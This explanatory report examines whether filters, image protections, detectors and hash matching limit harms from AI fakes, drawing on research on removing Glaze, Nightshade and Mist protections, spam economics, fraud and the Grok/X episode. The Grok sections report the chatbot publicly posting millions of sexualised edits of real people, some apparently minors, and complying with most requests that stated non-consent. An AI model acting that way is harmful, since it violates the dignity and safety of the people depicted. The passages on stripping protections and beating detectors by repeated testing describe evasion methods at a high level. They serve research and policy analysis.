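A company that knew nothing about the tools could defeat them by switching to a newer model. Version 1.0 of Fawkes, from April 2021, worked every time against the model its developers had targeted but failed against MagFace, a face recognition model released a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a system that the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey. Because the models were about as old as the tools, these results are better evidence that the tools failed on unfamiliar models than that they became less effective with age. In a separate test over a longer period, alterations computed against the leading image classifiers of 2015 fooled other classifiers of that time but had almost no effect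 on later ones.

Updating the tool did not protect users who had relied on the old version. When half of a user's photographs carried the original Fawkes alteration and half the new one, even the model that the new version could fool every time had an error rate of only 6%. The recognition system identifies a face by finding the most similar photograph in its collection, so a few weakly protected pictures can be enough to identify the user. A single unprotected photograph also greatly weakened the protection. Fawkes's developers had reported better results for partly protected collections, but with a different kind of recognition system and an added decoy identity.

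The experiments used tidy photographs and had only one person at a time using protection, which made the company's task easier. But they also made it harder by counting only the model's first guess, when police might accept a list of 50 candidates. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues were most concerned about people who would otherwise have kept their photographs offline, because they end up with less privacy than before if they post because they trust the tool.

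### Removing protection from artwork

An artist's style may change faster than a face, but someone who wants to imitate it needs only about 20 pictures, which can be old. Researchers have been looking for ways to remove the protection from pictures since 2023, when a method called IMPRESS appeared. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the Glaze team's tests of the method and reports that it had little effect except on famous historical artists, whose work the image generator had already learned from its original training data.

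Hönig, Rando and colleagues had more success against Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, using tools that were already widely available (*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, 2025). Their most effective method uses a general image model to repaint much of a picture's fine detail, which replaces the protective changes. In a user study, people compared imitations made by models trained on cleaned pictures with imitations made by models trained on pictures that had never been protected. With the best method, people preferred the imitations based on cleaned pictures at a median rate above 40% for each of the three tools, compared with the 50% expected if cleaning removed the protection completely. The researchers also tested newer versions, Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2, but showed those results for only one artist's work.

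*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) exploits the fact that anyone can run the protection tools. Its program learns from examples what the tools' changes look like, so it can recognise a protected picture, estimate the change and remove it. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, this works because the changes are more regular than the pictures they alter. The Glaze team had hoped to prevent this by keeping its code private and varying the changes for each artwork, but LightShed needs only the tool's output, and a single trained version can recognise changes made by several tools.

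LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no unaltered ones. In the earlier example, artists needed at least 2,000 altered pictures to make a company's model draw cats instead of dogs. If LightShed removed 99.98% of altered pictures, the artists would have to post about 10 million for 2,000 to remain.

The researchers release LightShed's code only on request and only for research. One of them, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, told the University of Cambridge that he saw the work as "a chance to co-evolve defenses". Better tools could protect pictures artists have not yet posted, but not copies that companies already hold.

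### Ordinary image models as cleaning tools

People may not need a special program like LightShed to remove image protections. In eight case studies on six protection schemes, Pleimling and colleagues tried general models that edit or redraw pictures, without adapting them to any particular scheme. These models reduce a picture to its visually important features, then rebuild it to resemble the clean pictures in their training data, so faint added patterns tend to disappear.

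| Scheme | Purpose | Measure | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Prevent face manipulation | Faces the attacker could reproduce | 0% | 78% |
| Mist | Prevent style imitation | Imitations with the right style among a classifier's top three guesses | 1% | 75% |
| SIREN | Trace pictures used in training | Generated pictures traced | 100% | 2% |
| PRC | Watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 26% |
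| Tree-Ring | Watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 68% |
| VINE | Watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 88% |

Only UnGANable and Mist are meant to prevent misuse of a picture. The other four schemes help people recognise or trace a picture afterwards, and two of those held up fairly well against the general models. VINE's watermark was concentrated near the edges, so a barely noticeable crop cut detection to 7%.

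The results for the two preventive schemes also need some qualification. UnGANable starts at 0% because the researchers excluded faces it had failed to protect. They tested Mist on 19 pictures by Van Gogh, so the Glaze team's earlier objection about famous artists applies too. Van Gogh was also the classifier's top prediction for only 4% of the imitations made after cleaning.

In a second test of Mist, 15 people compared pairs of generated cat pictures. In more than 80% of pairs, they rated cats made from Mist pictures cleaned with GPT-4o, OpenAI's commercial model, as more fitting than cats made from unprotected pictures. They usually preferred cats made from unprotected pictures to those made after cleaning with LightShed, so LightShed may be less effective against Mist than against Nightshade. But each comparison had only about 20 pairs, and participants showed no clear preference between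 cats made from unprotected pictures and cats made from uncleaned Mist pictures. The test therefore did not establish that Mist had prevented good imitations before cleaning.

Newer models were generally better at removing protection. The oldest of the four open models did worst in every test that compared all four, though the newest was not always the best. After a leading open model tried to remove the PRC watermark, it was still detected in 26% of the pictures. When the researchers gave those pictures to GPT-4o, the overall detection rate fell to 6%. The owner of a photograph posted in 2023 therefore has to worry about models that did not exist when the protection was designed. Improvements in ordinary image editing may also make models better at removing protection, even if nobody is trying to attack protection tools.

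### Protection designed to survive cleaning

A tool's designers could anticipate the attack by searching for a change to the picture that survives cleaning. Pleimling and colleagues built a version of UnGANable that ran the picture through an image model after every step of this search. They tested it on 17 faces whose ordinary protection they had already removed. Cleaning still succeeded on 83% of them, so the new design saved about three faces. With a similar version of SIREN, tracing still fell from 99% to zero. In both cases the search stopped making progress, apparently because each round of cleaning undid the previous step.

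Durable protection may still be possible, even though one approach has failed twice. The researchers think that broad, gradual changes to a picture might survive better than fine ones, since image models are more likely to keep them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues considered a tool that would use a different secret for each user, so a company could not learn its pattern from someone else's pictures. They called designing such a tool an open problem and noted that it would still be vulnerable to better models.

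*Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a protection's own effect to undo it. Protection makes an image generator encode a picture wrongly, so decoding the result gives a picture that doesn't match the one the generator was given. An attacker can use this mismatch to correct the encoding, without knowing which tool the owner used or having the original picture. Xu and colleagues report that their method beat the leading protections and worked better than earlier attacks, including IMPRESS.

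A mathematical guarantee, such as the one CSIRO's researchers claim, would be more useful than another good test result, because a proof could cover models that nobody has built yet.

### The Glaze team's reply

The Glaze team accepted much of what Hönig and colleagues found. In its own tests, their method greatly weakened the first version of Glaze and had some effect on version 2.0. But the team objected that removing the protection also removes some of the artist's work. Heavily textured pictures, faces and high-contrast art lose the detail that an imitator wants to copy, while smooth, flat pictures such as cartoons lose less, and their protection is easier to remove.

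The team released Glaze 2.1, which was meant to resist the attack, and first tested it against its own reconstruction of the cleaning method. After Hönig's group shared the original code, the team added results from it and acknowledged that it produced better pictures than the reconstruction. The team still judged version 2.1 stronger than earlier ones, though with large differences between artists and styles. Its published evidence is a set of sample images of a detailed photograph, a highly textured artwork and a smoother one. These show that results vary but give no success rate to compare with the user study. The Glaze website's announcement of the current version, 2.2, mentions support for new graphics cards but no further resistance to attacks.

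The main disagreement is whether imperfect protection is worth having. Hönig and colleagues warn that it gives artists a false sense of security. The Glaze team answers with its comparison to spam filters, and adds that artists know they will have to update their tools and protect their pictures again.

The comparison with spam filtering holds for some opponents. If an artist replaces every picture in an online portfolio, someone who first visits next year will find only pictures with the newest protection. But someone who saved the old pictures, or downloads them from an archive, can ignore the replacements. Spammers can't avoid an updated filter this way, because they have to get each new message past the current version. In an interview for The Markup's *Meet Nightshade, a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023), Shan agreed that Nightshade came too late for pictures that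 companies had already scraped.

### Does protection still deter careless or large-scale misuse?

The makers also claim, more modestly, that protection makes misuse harder. Nobody has refuted this for people who don't try to remove the protection. In most of these experiments it worked until the researchers attacked it, and a teenager making a fake on impulse may not know that it can be removed. If 80% of would-be abusers never try to remove it, and it spoils 90% of their attempts, protection would prevent 72% of the fakes that would otherwise have succeeded, even though anyone could get around it.

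However, many careless abusers use someone else's software. One skilled operator of a nudify site could remove the protection from every photograph that customers upload, and the customers would not need to know anything about it. Operators have little reason to do this while few people protect their photographs, so protection may deter casual misuse best when it is rare. If a large platform protected every upload, as some developers propose, nudify sites would lose customers unless they adapted. Protection may do little to deter sexual edits even when it is rare, since most of the tools that Qiwei and colleagues tested failed to prevent them.

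A company that scrapes millions of pictures has a similar reason to invest in cleaning, because it can spread the cost over all of them. With a program as accurate as LightShed, the company could either discard nearly every Nightshade picture, which would suit artists who only want to stay out of training, or clean the pictures and keep them. The law and the company's own policy will determine its choice, so the protection would serve mainly as a notice that the artist objects.

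No published study has counted how many abusers encounter a protected picture, or how many then give up, remove the protection or choose another victim. No independent user study has tested Glaze 2.1 or 2.2 on a wide range of living artists. A platform could provide much better evidence by offering protection to a random half of its willing users and comparing how many people in each half later reported fakes. It would need to follow them for several years, because results from the first few months would provide little evidence about stored copies.

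For now, protection seems worthwhile for artists who have to post their work anyway and can accept the visible marks and the wait. It is a poor reason to post a photograph the owner would otherwise keep private.

### Detectors can change, but forgers can test them

AI-fake detectors fall between mail filters and protected pictures in how far defenders can still adapt. Developers can update a detector, so the next version may catch a fake that the current one misses. A platform can also run the new version on videos it already stores, much as Microsoft removes dangerous emails after delivery. A saved copy of an old detector doesn't help a forger once the platform has replaced it.

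The forger acts after seeing the current detector. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues noted that the advantage shifts to whoever alters an image to get past a finished model, because the model's owner has already committed to a defence. Anyone who can use a detector can check a fake before posting it and discard any version it flags, as spammers do with test accounts.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of the fakes from some generator. If a forger makes 20 versions of a fake and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. With 60 versions, the chance is 95%. Versions of the same fake tend to resemble each other, so the forger could need many more, but a generator can produce them easily. The forger then posts only a version that passed, so the 95% detection rate no longer applies to the fakes the platform receives.

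Public access to detectors is useful, since journalists used SynthID to expose political fakes and a victim may need evidence that an image is false. But by opening its watermark detector to everyone, Google also lets forgers check whether a watermark is still readable. Operators could limit checks per person, watch for repeated uploads of nearly the same image, or give a verdict instead of a score. None of these would fully solve the problem, because the simulated spammers in Lowd and Meek's experiment succeeded with only verdicts, and a forger can run free detectors at home without limit.

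A platform could keep its own detector private and let the public use a different one. A forger whose fake passed the public detector would then be less sure that it would get past the platform's. But changes that fool one detector can also help fool another, and BitMind's detector did much worse on images that other researchers had altered to fool different detectors. Frequent updates also make forgers less certain, because a fake that passes now may fail after the next update.

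Once an updated detector recognises a fake, the platform can delete its own copy, but not the copies viewers have already downloaded. Those viewers can keep the fake, send it privately or post it on a site that uses no detector.

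## Does blocking most copies prevent most of the harm?

Filter operators usually report the share of messages or images they block. Spam is a bulk harm, meaning that each message delivered adds a little wasted time, so the share blocked is a good guide to the harm prevented. In a single-success harm, the first message or image that gets through causes most of the damage. For example, a company that wires $1 million to a fraudster gains little from having blocked the previous 99 requests.

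Suppose an abuser makes 20 attempts against one target, and a filter has the same independent chance of blocking each one. The table compares the two kinds of harm.

| Share of attempts blocked | Bulk harm that remains | Chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 88% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2% |

A filter that blocks 90% of copies prevents most of the harm from bulk abuse, but it leaves the target of a determined abuser almost as exposed as before, because that abuser can keep trying until a copy gets through. If an abuser tries each target only once, the filter prevents 90% of both kinds of harm.

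### Why partial blocking hurts spammers

In one of Reiley and Rao's examples, a spammer pays $30 to send 5 million messages and makes $50 profit on each sale, so one sale per 8.3 million messages is enough to break even. A filter does not change the cost of sending, so a larger share of the messages that still arrive must lead to sales for the spammer to break even. The last column of the table shows the profit on 5 million messages if one in every million delivered leads to a sale.

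| Share delivered | Sales needed to break even | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 per 8.3 million delivered | $220 |
| 50% | 1 per 4.2 million delivered | $95 |
| 10% | 1 per 833,000 delivered | −$5 |
| 1% | 1 per 83,000 delivered | −$27.50 |

Halving delivery cuts the profit by more than half. A weaker campaign, with one sale per 5 million messages delivered, would go from a $20 profit to a $5 loss, and sending more would only add to the loss. In the earlier example, spammers cancelled out a 99% filter by sending 100 times as many messages, but that works only while the average message earns more than it costs to send. A filter can therefore reduce the number of attempts as well as the share that gets through.

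### What a botnet's spam earned

Real campaigns can run close to this margin. In 2008 researchers took over part of the Storm botnet and changed the links in its drug advertisements to lead to a harmless copy of the pharmacy's website. Over 26 days, the infected computers tried to send almost 350 million of these messages, and mail servers accepted about 83 million. The site had 10,522 visitors, 28 of whom tried to buy something. The researchers counted these attempts as sales, although the site showed an error message at the checkout. Reiley and Rao put this at about one sale per 3 million delivered messages, and say that blocklists stopped the three-quarters of messages that weren't delivered.

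Sending the messages would have cost about $2,100 at $30 per 5 million, and 28 sales at $50 each would have brought in $1,400. If servers had accepted every message and people had responded at the same rate, the campaign would have made about 118 sales and a profit of roughly $3,800. At those prices, blocking three-quarters of the messages turned that profit into a loss of about $700.

Storm kept advertising drugs anyway. The researchers suspected that its operators were selling the drugs themselves and so did not have to pay others to send the messages. They estimated that the whole botnet could earn about $3.5 million a year from drugs, before costs, but warned against applying the results of one campaign to others. They also thought its profits might be thin enough for new defences to hurt the business.

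Almost none of the messages reached the researchers' test inboxes at large webmail providers. About one in 15,000 got through at Gmail, and none did at Hotmail. Many smaller email domains seemed to have no effective filter, so a spammer could still find customers there.

### What spam costs everyone else

Reiley and Rao estimated in 2012 that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Other people therefore lost about $100 for every dollar of revenue. Reiley and Rao estimated the ratio for car theft at about ten to one.

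The $20 billion is a rough figure. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a website critical of unsolicited advertising, reconstructed most of it as follows:

- 1.2% of 90 billion daily spam messages reach inboxes, or about 394 billion a year.
- Deleting each one takes five seconds, or 547.5 million hours in total.
- At $25 an hour, that time is worth $13.7 billion.

Spending on anti-spam technology adds $6.5 billion. Stop Junk Mail objected that the calculation attributes the cost of the whole world's spam to the United States, and that a few seconds spent deleting messages do not necessarily cost the economy anything. The economist Joshua Gans suggested in *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (Digitopoly, 2012) that deleting a message takes closer to one second, which would reduce the cost of users' time to $2.8 billion.

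The share of spam that reaches inboxes affects the estimate even more. A draft of Reiley and Rao's article gave 700,000 out of 382 million messages as 1.8%, when it is 0.18%. If the published 1.2% were also ten times too high, the cost of users' time would fall to about $1.4 billion. With this change and Gans's, the total would be about $6.8 billion, still 34 times spammers' revenue. Nearly all of that total would be spending on technology, and the figure for that spending is also a rough estimate.

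Spam filters save users far more time than the remaining spam wastes. Reiley and Rao calculated that without anti-spam technology, people would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of more than $1 trillion. They did not expect the cost to actually reach that figure, because most people would stop using email first.

Thin profits also make spammers vulnerable to small increases in cost. A charge of a hundredth of a cent per message would raise the price of sending 5 million from $30 to $530, and the spammer would need one sale per 472,000 messages. But email has no payment system, and Reiley and Rao warned that criminals could hijack accounts to collect payments for themselves. They preferred acting against the banks that process spammers' payments. They also discussed a colleague's idea of placing fake orders with the shops. Gans had suggested a similar plan to Yahoo and Google, and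 learned that US law would treat it as an attack.

### Fraud that needs only one success

Business email compromise brings in much more money per victim. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints, with $3.05 billion in losses, or about $123,000 per complaint. Phishing and spoofing led to nearly eight times as many complaints, but the average loss was about $1,100.

A criminal who might gain $123,000 can afford to study a company and write to the right employee. Suppose each attempt costs $100 to prepare and one in 50 would succeed without a filter. Blocking 90% of the attempts would reduce the success rate to one in 500 and raise the cost of each success to $50,000, leaving a profit of $73,000. Blocking 99% would raise the cost to $500,000 and make the fraud unprofitable. Filtering can deter this crime too, but it has to work very well on carefully written messages,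 including those from hijacked accounts.

Losses have stayed near $3 billion for three years. They were $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024, even though the best commercial filters were catching nearly all ordinary spam. Losses might have been much higher without filters. Only 135 of the 2025 complaints, with losses of about $30 million, mentioned AI, but victims may not know when a criminal has used it.

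The engineering company Arup lost HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million, to a deepfake fraud in January 2024. According to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*, a finance employee in Hong Kong received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It asked for a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with what looked like the financial officer and other colleagues. A senior police officer said that everyone else on the call was fake and that the criminals had copied the voices from public recordings (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

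Over a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after checking with the company. An email filter could have stopped the first message, and a deepfake detector might have raised an alarm during the call, but each would have had to work that one time. A phone call to the real financial officer would have exposed the fraud however good the fake was. If the transfers were of equal size, calling after the first transfer would have saved 93% of the money.

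Banks can also limit the damage after a fraud succeeds. In 2025 an FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen money acted on 3,900 incidents of various kinds and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. In one case, a city office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a criminal's account. The FBI had alerted the receiving bank to the same account a month earlier, after a fraud in Missouri, and the city's bank recalled the money. The $679 million was only about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI that year, so most victims cannot count on a freeze.

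### Harm from an image that few people see

A sexual deepfake can hurt its victim before anyone else sees it. In sextortion, an offender threatens to publish a sexual image unless the victim pays or sends more images. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion in 2025, including 11,316 from people under 20. Those young people lost an average of about $115, so financial losses are a poor measure of the harm. The FBI warns that shame, fear and confusion often keep victims from asking for help.

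These reports cover real and fake images, and some offenders only claim to have a picture. AI makes their threats more believable because they can now make a fake picture from an ordinary photograph. A platform's filter cannot prevent this harm if the offender shows the image only to the victim.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, has seen both problems. IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* says reports to its service for young people have already passed the total for 2025, and 95% involve boys. Hundreds of British under-18s who reported sexual images of themselves said the images were faked or manipulated, according to IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*.

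Most victims in the RMIT survey, which counted threats as well as published images, reported effects on their lives, but this finding does not show how much of the harm depends on audience size. A larger audience probably makes the harm worse, but for a teenager, ten classmates may include most of the people whose opinion matters.

### How hash matching stops repeat uploads

Victims can stop some copies from spreading through hash matching, which recognises a known image by its fingerprint, or hash. StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, uses it for non-consensual intimate images of adults. *How StopNCII.org Works* describes the process:

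1. The victim selects the image on their own phone or computer.
2. Software on the device computes a hash and sends only the hash to StopNCII. The image stays on the device.
3. The victim receives a case number and sets a PIN, which they need to check the case later.
4. Participating platforms compare the hash with images on their services. They remove a matching image if it breaks their rules on intimate images.
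5. StopNCII continues to look for matches periodically.

StopNCII uses the methods PDQ for images and MD5 for videos, according to *Google Partners with StopNCII.org to Combat Non-Consensual Imagery* (2025). PDQ shrinks a picture and measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark, recording a one for each measurement above the median and a zero for each one below. Saving the picture at a lower quality changes few of these digits, whereas two unrelated pictures typically differ in about 128. A platform might treat two pictures as a match if they differ in 31 or fewer. Any change to a file completely changes its MD5 result, so someone can avoid a match by saving a video in another format.

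Hash matching finds copies of known images without judging whether they are fake, so new AI generators do not make it less accurate at this task. If a platform checks each upload immediately, it can block a known image before anyone sees it, as Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* explains. This can spare victims from repeatedly searching for and reporting the same picture.

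SWGfL reported in late 2025 that StopNCII had protected 2 million images. That figure indicates how many people have sought help, but not how many uploads the service has stopped. Data from a separate IWF service for smaller platforms better indicate how often known images reappear. In 2025, the service compared 12.6 million images and videos with the IWF's list and confirmed 16,339 matches to known child sexual abuse material, about one in 770, according to IWF's *Image Intercept*. Neither figure shows how many abusive images were missing from the lists.

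Hash matching cannot stop the first upload of an image nobody has reported. Suppose people try to upload a picture 100 times and the victim submits its hash after the tenth. Even if platforms block all 90 later attempts, the first ten may already have reached everyone the victim knows. A legal deadline for removal would shorten the time those copies stay online, but people could still see and save them before they are removed.

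The victim also needs a copy of the image to compute its hash, and may know only that one is circulating. With AI, an offender can use the same photograph to make a new fake with a different pose or background, which will usually have a very different hash. If an offender makes 20 versions and the victim finds five, platforms will not recognise the other 15. The supply of new images is also growing. The IWF found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

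A tool that searches for a person's face, like YouTube's, could find some of the new versions, but it would make more mistakes than a search for exact copies. Wider use of hash matching would help with known images. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, is extending it to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. However, the new rules apply to images of children. Hash matching also has no effect in private chats or on sites that don't use it.

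### Where the four harms fall

The four main harms from AI fakes lie at different points between bulk and single-success harm, and fraud covers most of the range.

| Harm | Position | Likely effect of blocking 90% of copies or attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Style imitation | Mostly bulk | Large, unless sellers replace the blocked pictures |
| Impersonation fraud through mass advertising | Closer to bulk | Large, unless scammers buy more advertisements |
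| Political deception | In between | Depends on who sees the remaining copies, and when |
| Sexual deepfakes | Closer to single-success | Limits the spread, but may come too late to prevent the worst harm |
| Impersonation fraud against a chosen target | Single-success | Small if the criminal can keep trying |

Investment scams with fake celebrities are closer to bulk fraud than to targeted fraud, even though the AI-related ones cost victims an average of about $145,000 per complaint. Each victim adds a separate loss, so blocking an advertisement before it reaches most people should prevent many of those losses. AI may be making targeted fraud more like bulk fraud, since the FBI says scammers use it to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim.

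Political deception usually needs a large audience. If a fake reaches a million voters and changes the votes of 1%, cutting its audience by 90% would reduce the number of changed votes from 10,000 to 1,000. That difference could decide a close election. But blocking 90% of the copies may not cut the audience by 90%, because one post from a famous account can get more views than thousands of others. A fake released the night before an election can also change votes before anyone corrects it. Some political fakes can do harm with only one viewer, such as an official who acts on a forged order.

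Imitations reduce an artist's income gradually, as buyers choose them over new commissions. If an online marketplace removed 90% of the imitations, the artist could recover much of that income, unless buyers found the same pictures elsewhere. Preventing harm with protection tools such as Glaze is harder, because one person who trains a model on the artist's work can share the model, and everyone who downloads it can make as many new pictures as they like.

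## Do the companies that could filter have reason to?

Email providers spend money receiving, checking and storing spam, and users may leave if junk fills their inboxes. Providers earn nothing from spam, because the spammer pays a botnet's owner instead. They therefore had a financial reason to filter it and did not need a law to make them do so.

### How filtering helped the largest email providers

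Filtering costs a large provider less per user. A $20 million annual budget for a filtering team comes to $20 per user at a service with one million users, but 10 cents at one with 200 million. A large provider also learns of new spam sooner, because more of its users can report it.

Reiley and Rao found that the three largest webmail services increased their market share from 55% in 2006 to nearly 85% in 2012. They thought economies of scale in fighting spam were partly responsible. Free storage and other features also attracted users, so filtering probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

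Concentration among email providers made some defences easier. Gmail and Yahoo could require bulk senders to authenticate their email in 2024 because few businesses could do without access to those providers' users. But when a large provider wrongly blocks an honest sender, the sender has little choice except to satisfy that provider's rules.

Deepfake detection has similar economies of scale. Collecting examples from each new generator costs about the same for a small forum as for a network with a billion users. If a law required every site to run an up-to-date detector, small sites would probably have to buy one from a few large suppliers.

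### Platforms that earn money from scams

Social networks earn money from scammers who advertise on them. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta had projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It banned an advertiser only when its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and it charged other suspected scammers higher prices.

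Meta replied that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads. It said the higher prices were meant to make suspected scammers lose ad auctions. It also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months. Fewer reports could mean fewer scams, but people may also have stopped bothering to report them.

A better detector alone would not solve this problem, because the company still chooses how certain it must be before banning an advertiser. Suppose 1,000 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent. If the platform requires 95% certainty, they can all stay, including about 900 fraudsters. Banning them all would shut out about 100 honest businesses, which is a good reason for caution. But unlike an email provider blocking spam, the platform would also lose the income from all 1,000, which may make it more cautious than its users would like.

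Advertising systems can also direct scams to the people most likely to fall for them, because they learn who responds to which advertisements. Someone who clicks on one fake investment offer may see more of them. In September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began considering action against advertising practices that may help impersonation scams, including a change to its rule on impersonating governments and businesses. It invited comments until 30 November, according to PolicyRisk's *FTC Seeks Comments on Extending Mortgage Ad Info Rules*. Any new duty for platforms is therefore still some way off.

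Platforms also earn money from fakes that nobody paid to promote, because advertising beside a popular fake can bring in as much as advertising beside a popular genuine video. They do have some reason to remove fakes, which may drive away users or advertisers. YouTube depends on its creators for videos, which may be one reason it offered them its likeness tool first. A teenager shown in a sexual deepfake matters much less to a platform's revenue, and may not even use the platform where the picture is spreading.

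### Grok and X

The conflict of interest can be greater when one company owns both the image generator and the network. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, already owned the social network X when it built Grok's image editing into X in December 2025. A user could reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the result publicly.

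AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes 20,000 images that Grok's account posted between 25 December and 1 January. In 53% of them, people wore minimal clothing, and 81% of those people were women. About 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be under 18, though not all of these people wore minimal clothing. Grok followed simple requests, so users didn't have to trick it.

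Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the previous nine. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 images from an 11-day period and estimated a total of about three million sexualised images of men, women and children.

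A third estimate came from the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 a day, compared with 200,000 in the Times estimate and 270,000 in the Center's. The three estimates are fairly close in scale, given their different dates and definitions.

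The Center's sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The Center counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and neither it nor the Times could establish whether each person had agreed to the picture. The totals are therefore not counts of fake nudes or of victims. For comparison, MrDeepFakes, once one of the largest sites of its kind, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

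### Did xAI benefit?

Former employees told the Washington Post that xAI had loosened its limits on sexual material to make Grok more popular. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot. X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. X's existing defence relied largely on hash matching, which would not recognise a newly edited picture.

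Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. On 6 January X's head of product announced that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in X's history, but did not mention the images. Other events and news coverage of the scandal could explain some of this growth. But X evidently did not suffer the immediate loss of users that an email provider would fear if its spam filter failed.

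The episode also caused problems for xAI. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and authorities in several countries opened investigations. The company now faces lawsuits from people who say that users made sexual images of them with Grok.

### What xAI restricted, and what happened next

xAI and X introduced the main restrictions within a week of each other.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What users could still do |
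|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | On X, only paying users could make or edit images with Grok | Make images without paying in the separate Grok app |
| 14 January | Grok's X account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users | Make sexualised images privately in the app or on Grok's website |
| 14 January | X would block such images in places where they are illegal | Make them in Britain, according to tests by The Verge |

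The first restriction, which critics thought merely turned abuse into a paid feature, would have cut the number of images by about 78% if verified users had continued making them at the same rate. AI Forensics found that these users had made 22% of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards.

The share of images showing people in minimal clothing also fell, from 53% to under 10% by 13–14 January in AI Forensics' sample. Most of this fall came before X announced the second set of restrictions, so xAI may already have changed what Grok would produce, or paying users may have asked for different things. If this fall and the 78% fall in images are both right, the number of these pictures on X fell by about 96% in two weeks. Once xAI decided to act, it was able to greatly reduce the public abuse without waiting for a better detector.

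Grok still produced sexualised images in private use. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes tests in which nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented or was vulnerable. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, but with so few attempts the difference could be chance.

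ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests. A company could therefore build a chatbot that usually recognised such requests, at least when the user said the person had not consented. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, so the test doesn't show how Grok would have handled the most explicit requests.

In June, Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. In a July court filing quoted by Techdirt, xAI said that its rules prohibit undressing real people, and that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material, leading to at least 244 arrests. These figures show that xAI punishes some offenders, but not how many abusive images Grok still makes.

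xAI made these claims while suing one of its own users, whom it wants to pay for the legal costs his images have brought on the company. In a separate case against xAI, a plaintiff alleges that her stepfather chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. If that is common, stricter rules at the other AI companies will send some abusers to the most permissive one instead of stopping them.

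### What regulators can reach

Regulators have had trouble with the division between Grok and X. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, but said that the Online Safety Act limited its power to examine images made by standalone chatbots. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that the investigation therefore left out xAI. Digital Policy Alert records that in October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting.

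The European Commission announced its own investigation of X on 26 January. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including those from new features such as Grok. AI Forensics pointed out that the law covered X but not Grok's separate app or website, so xAI could restrict the feature on X and leave it open on the app or website.

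A European ban on nudification tools took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of the ones it has. She argues that the act's duties to reduce risk should have helped prevent the Grok scandal. Such duties give a company little reason to act early if it expects a penalty only years later, or none at all.

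### A legal deadline for removing images

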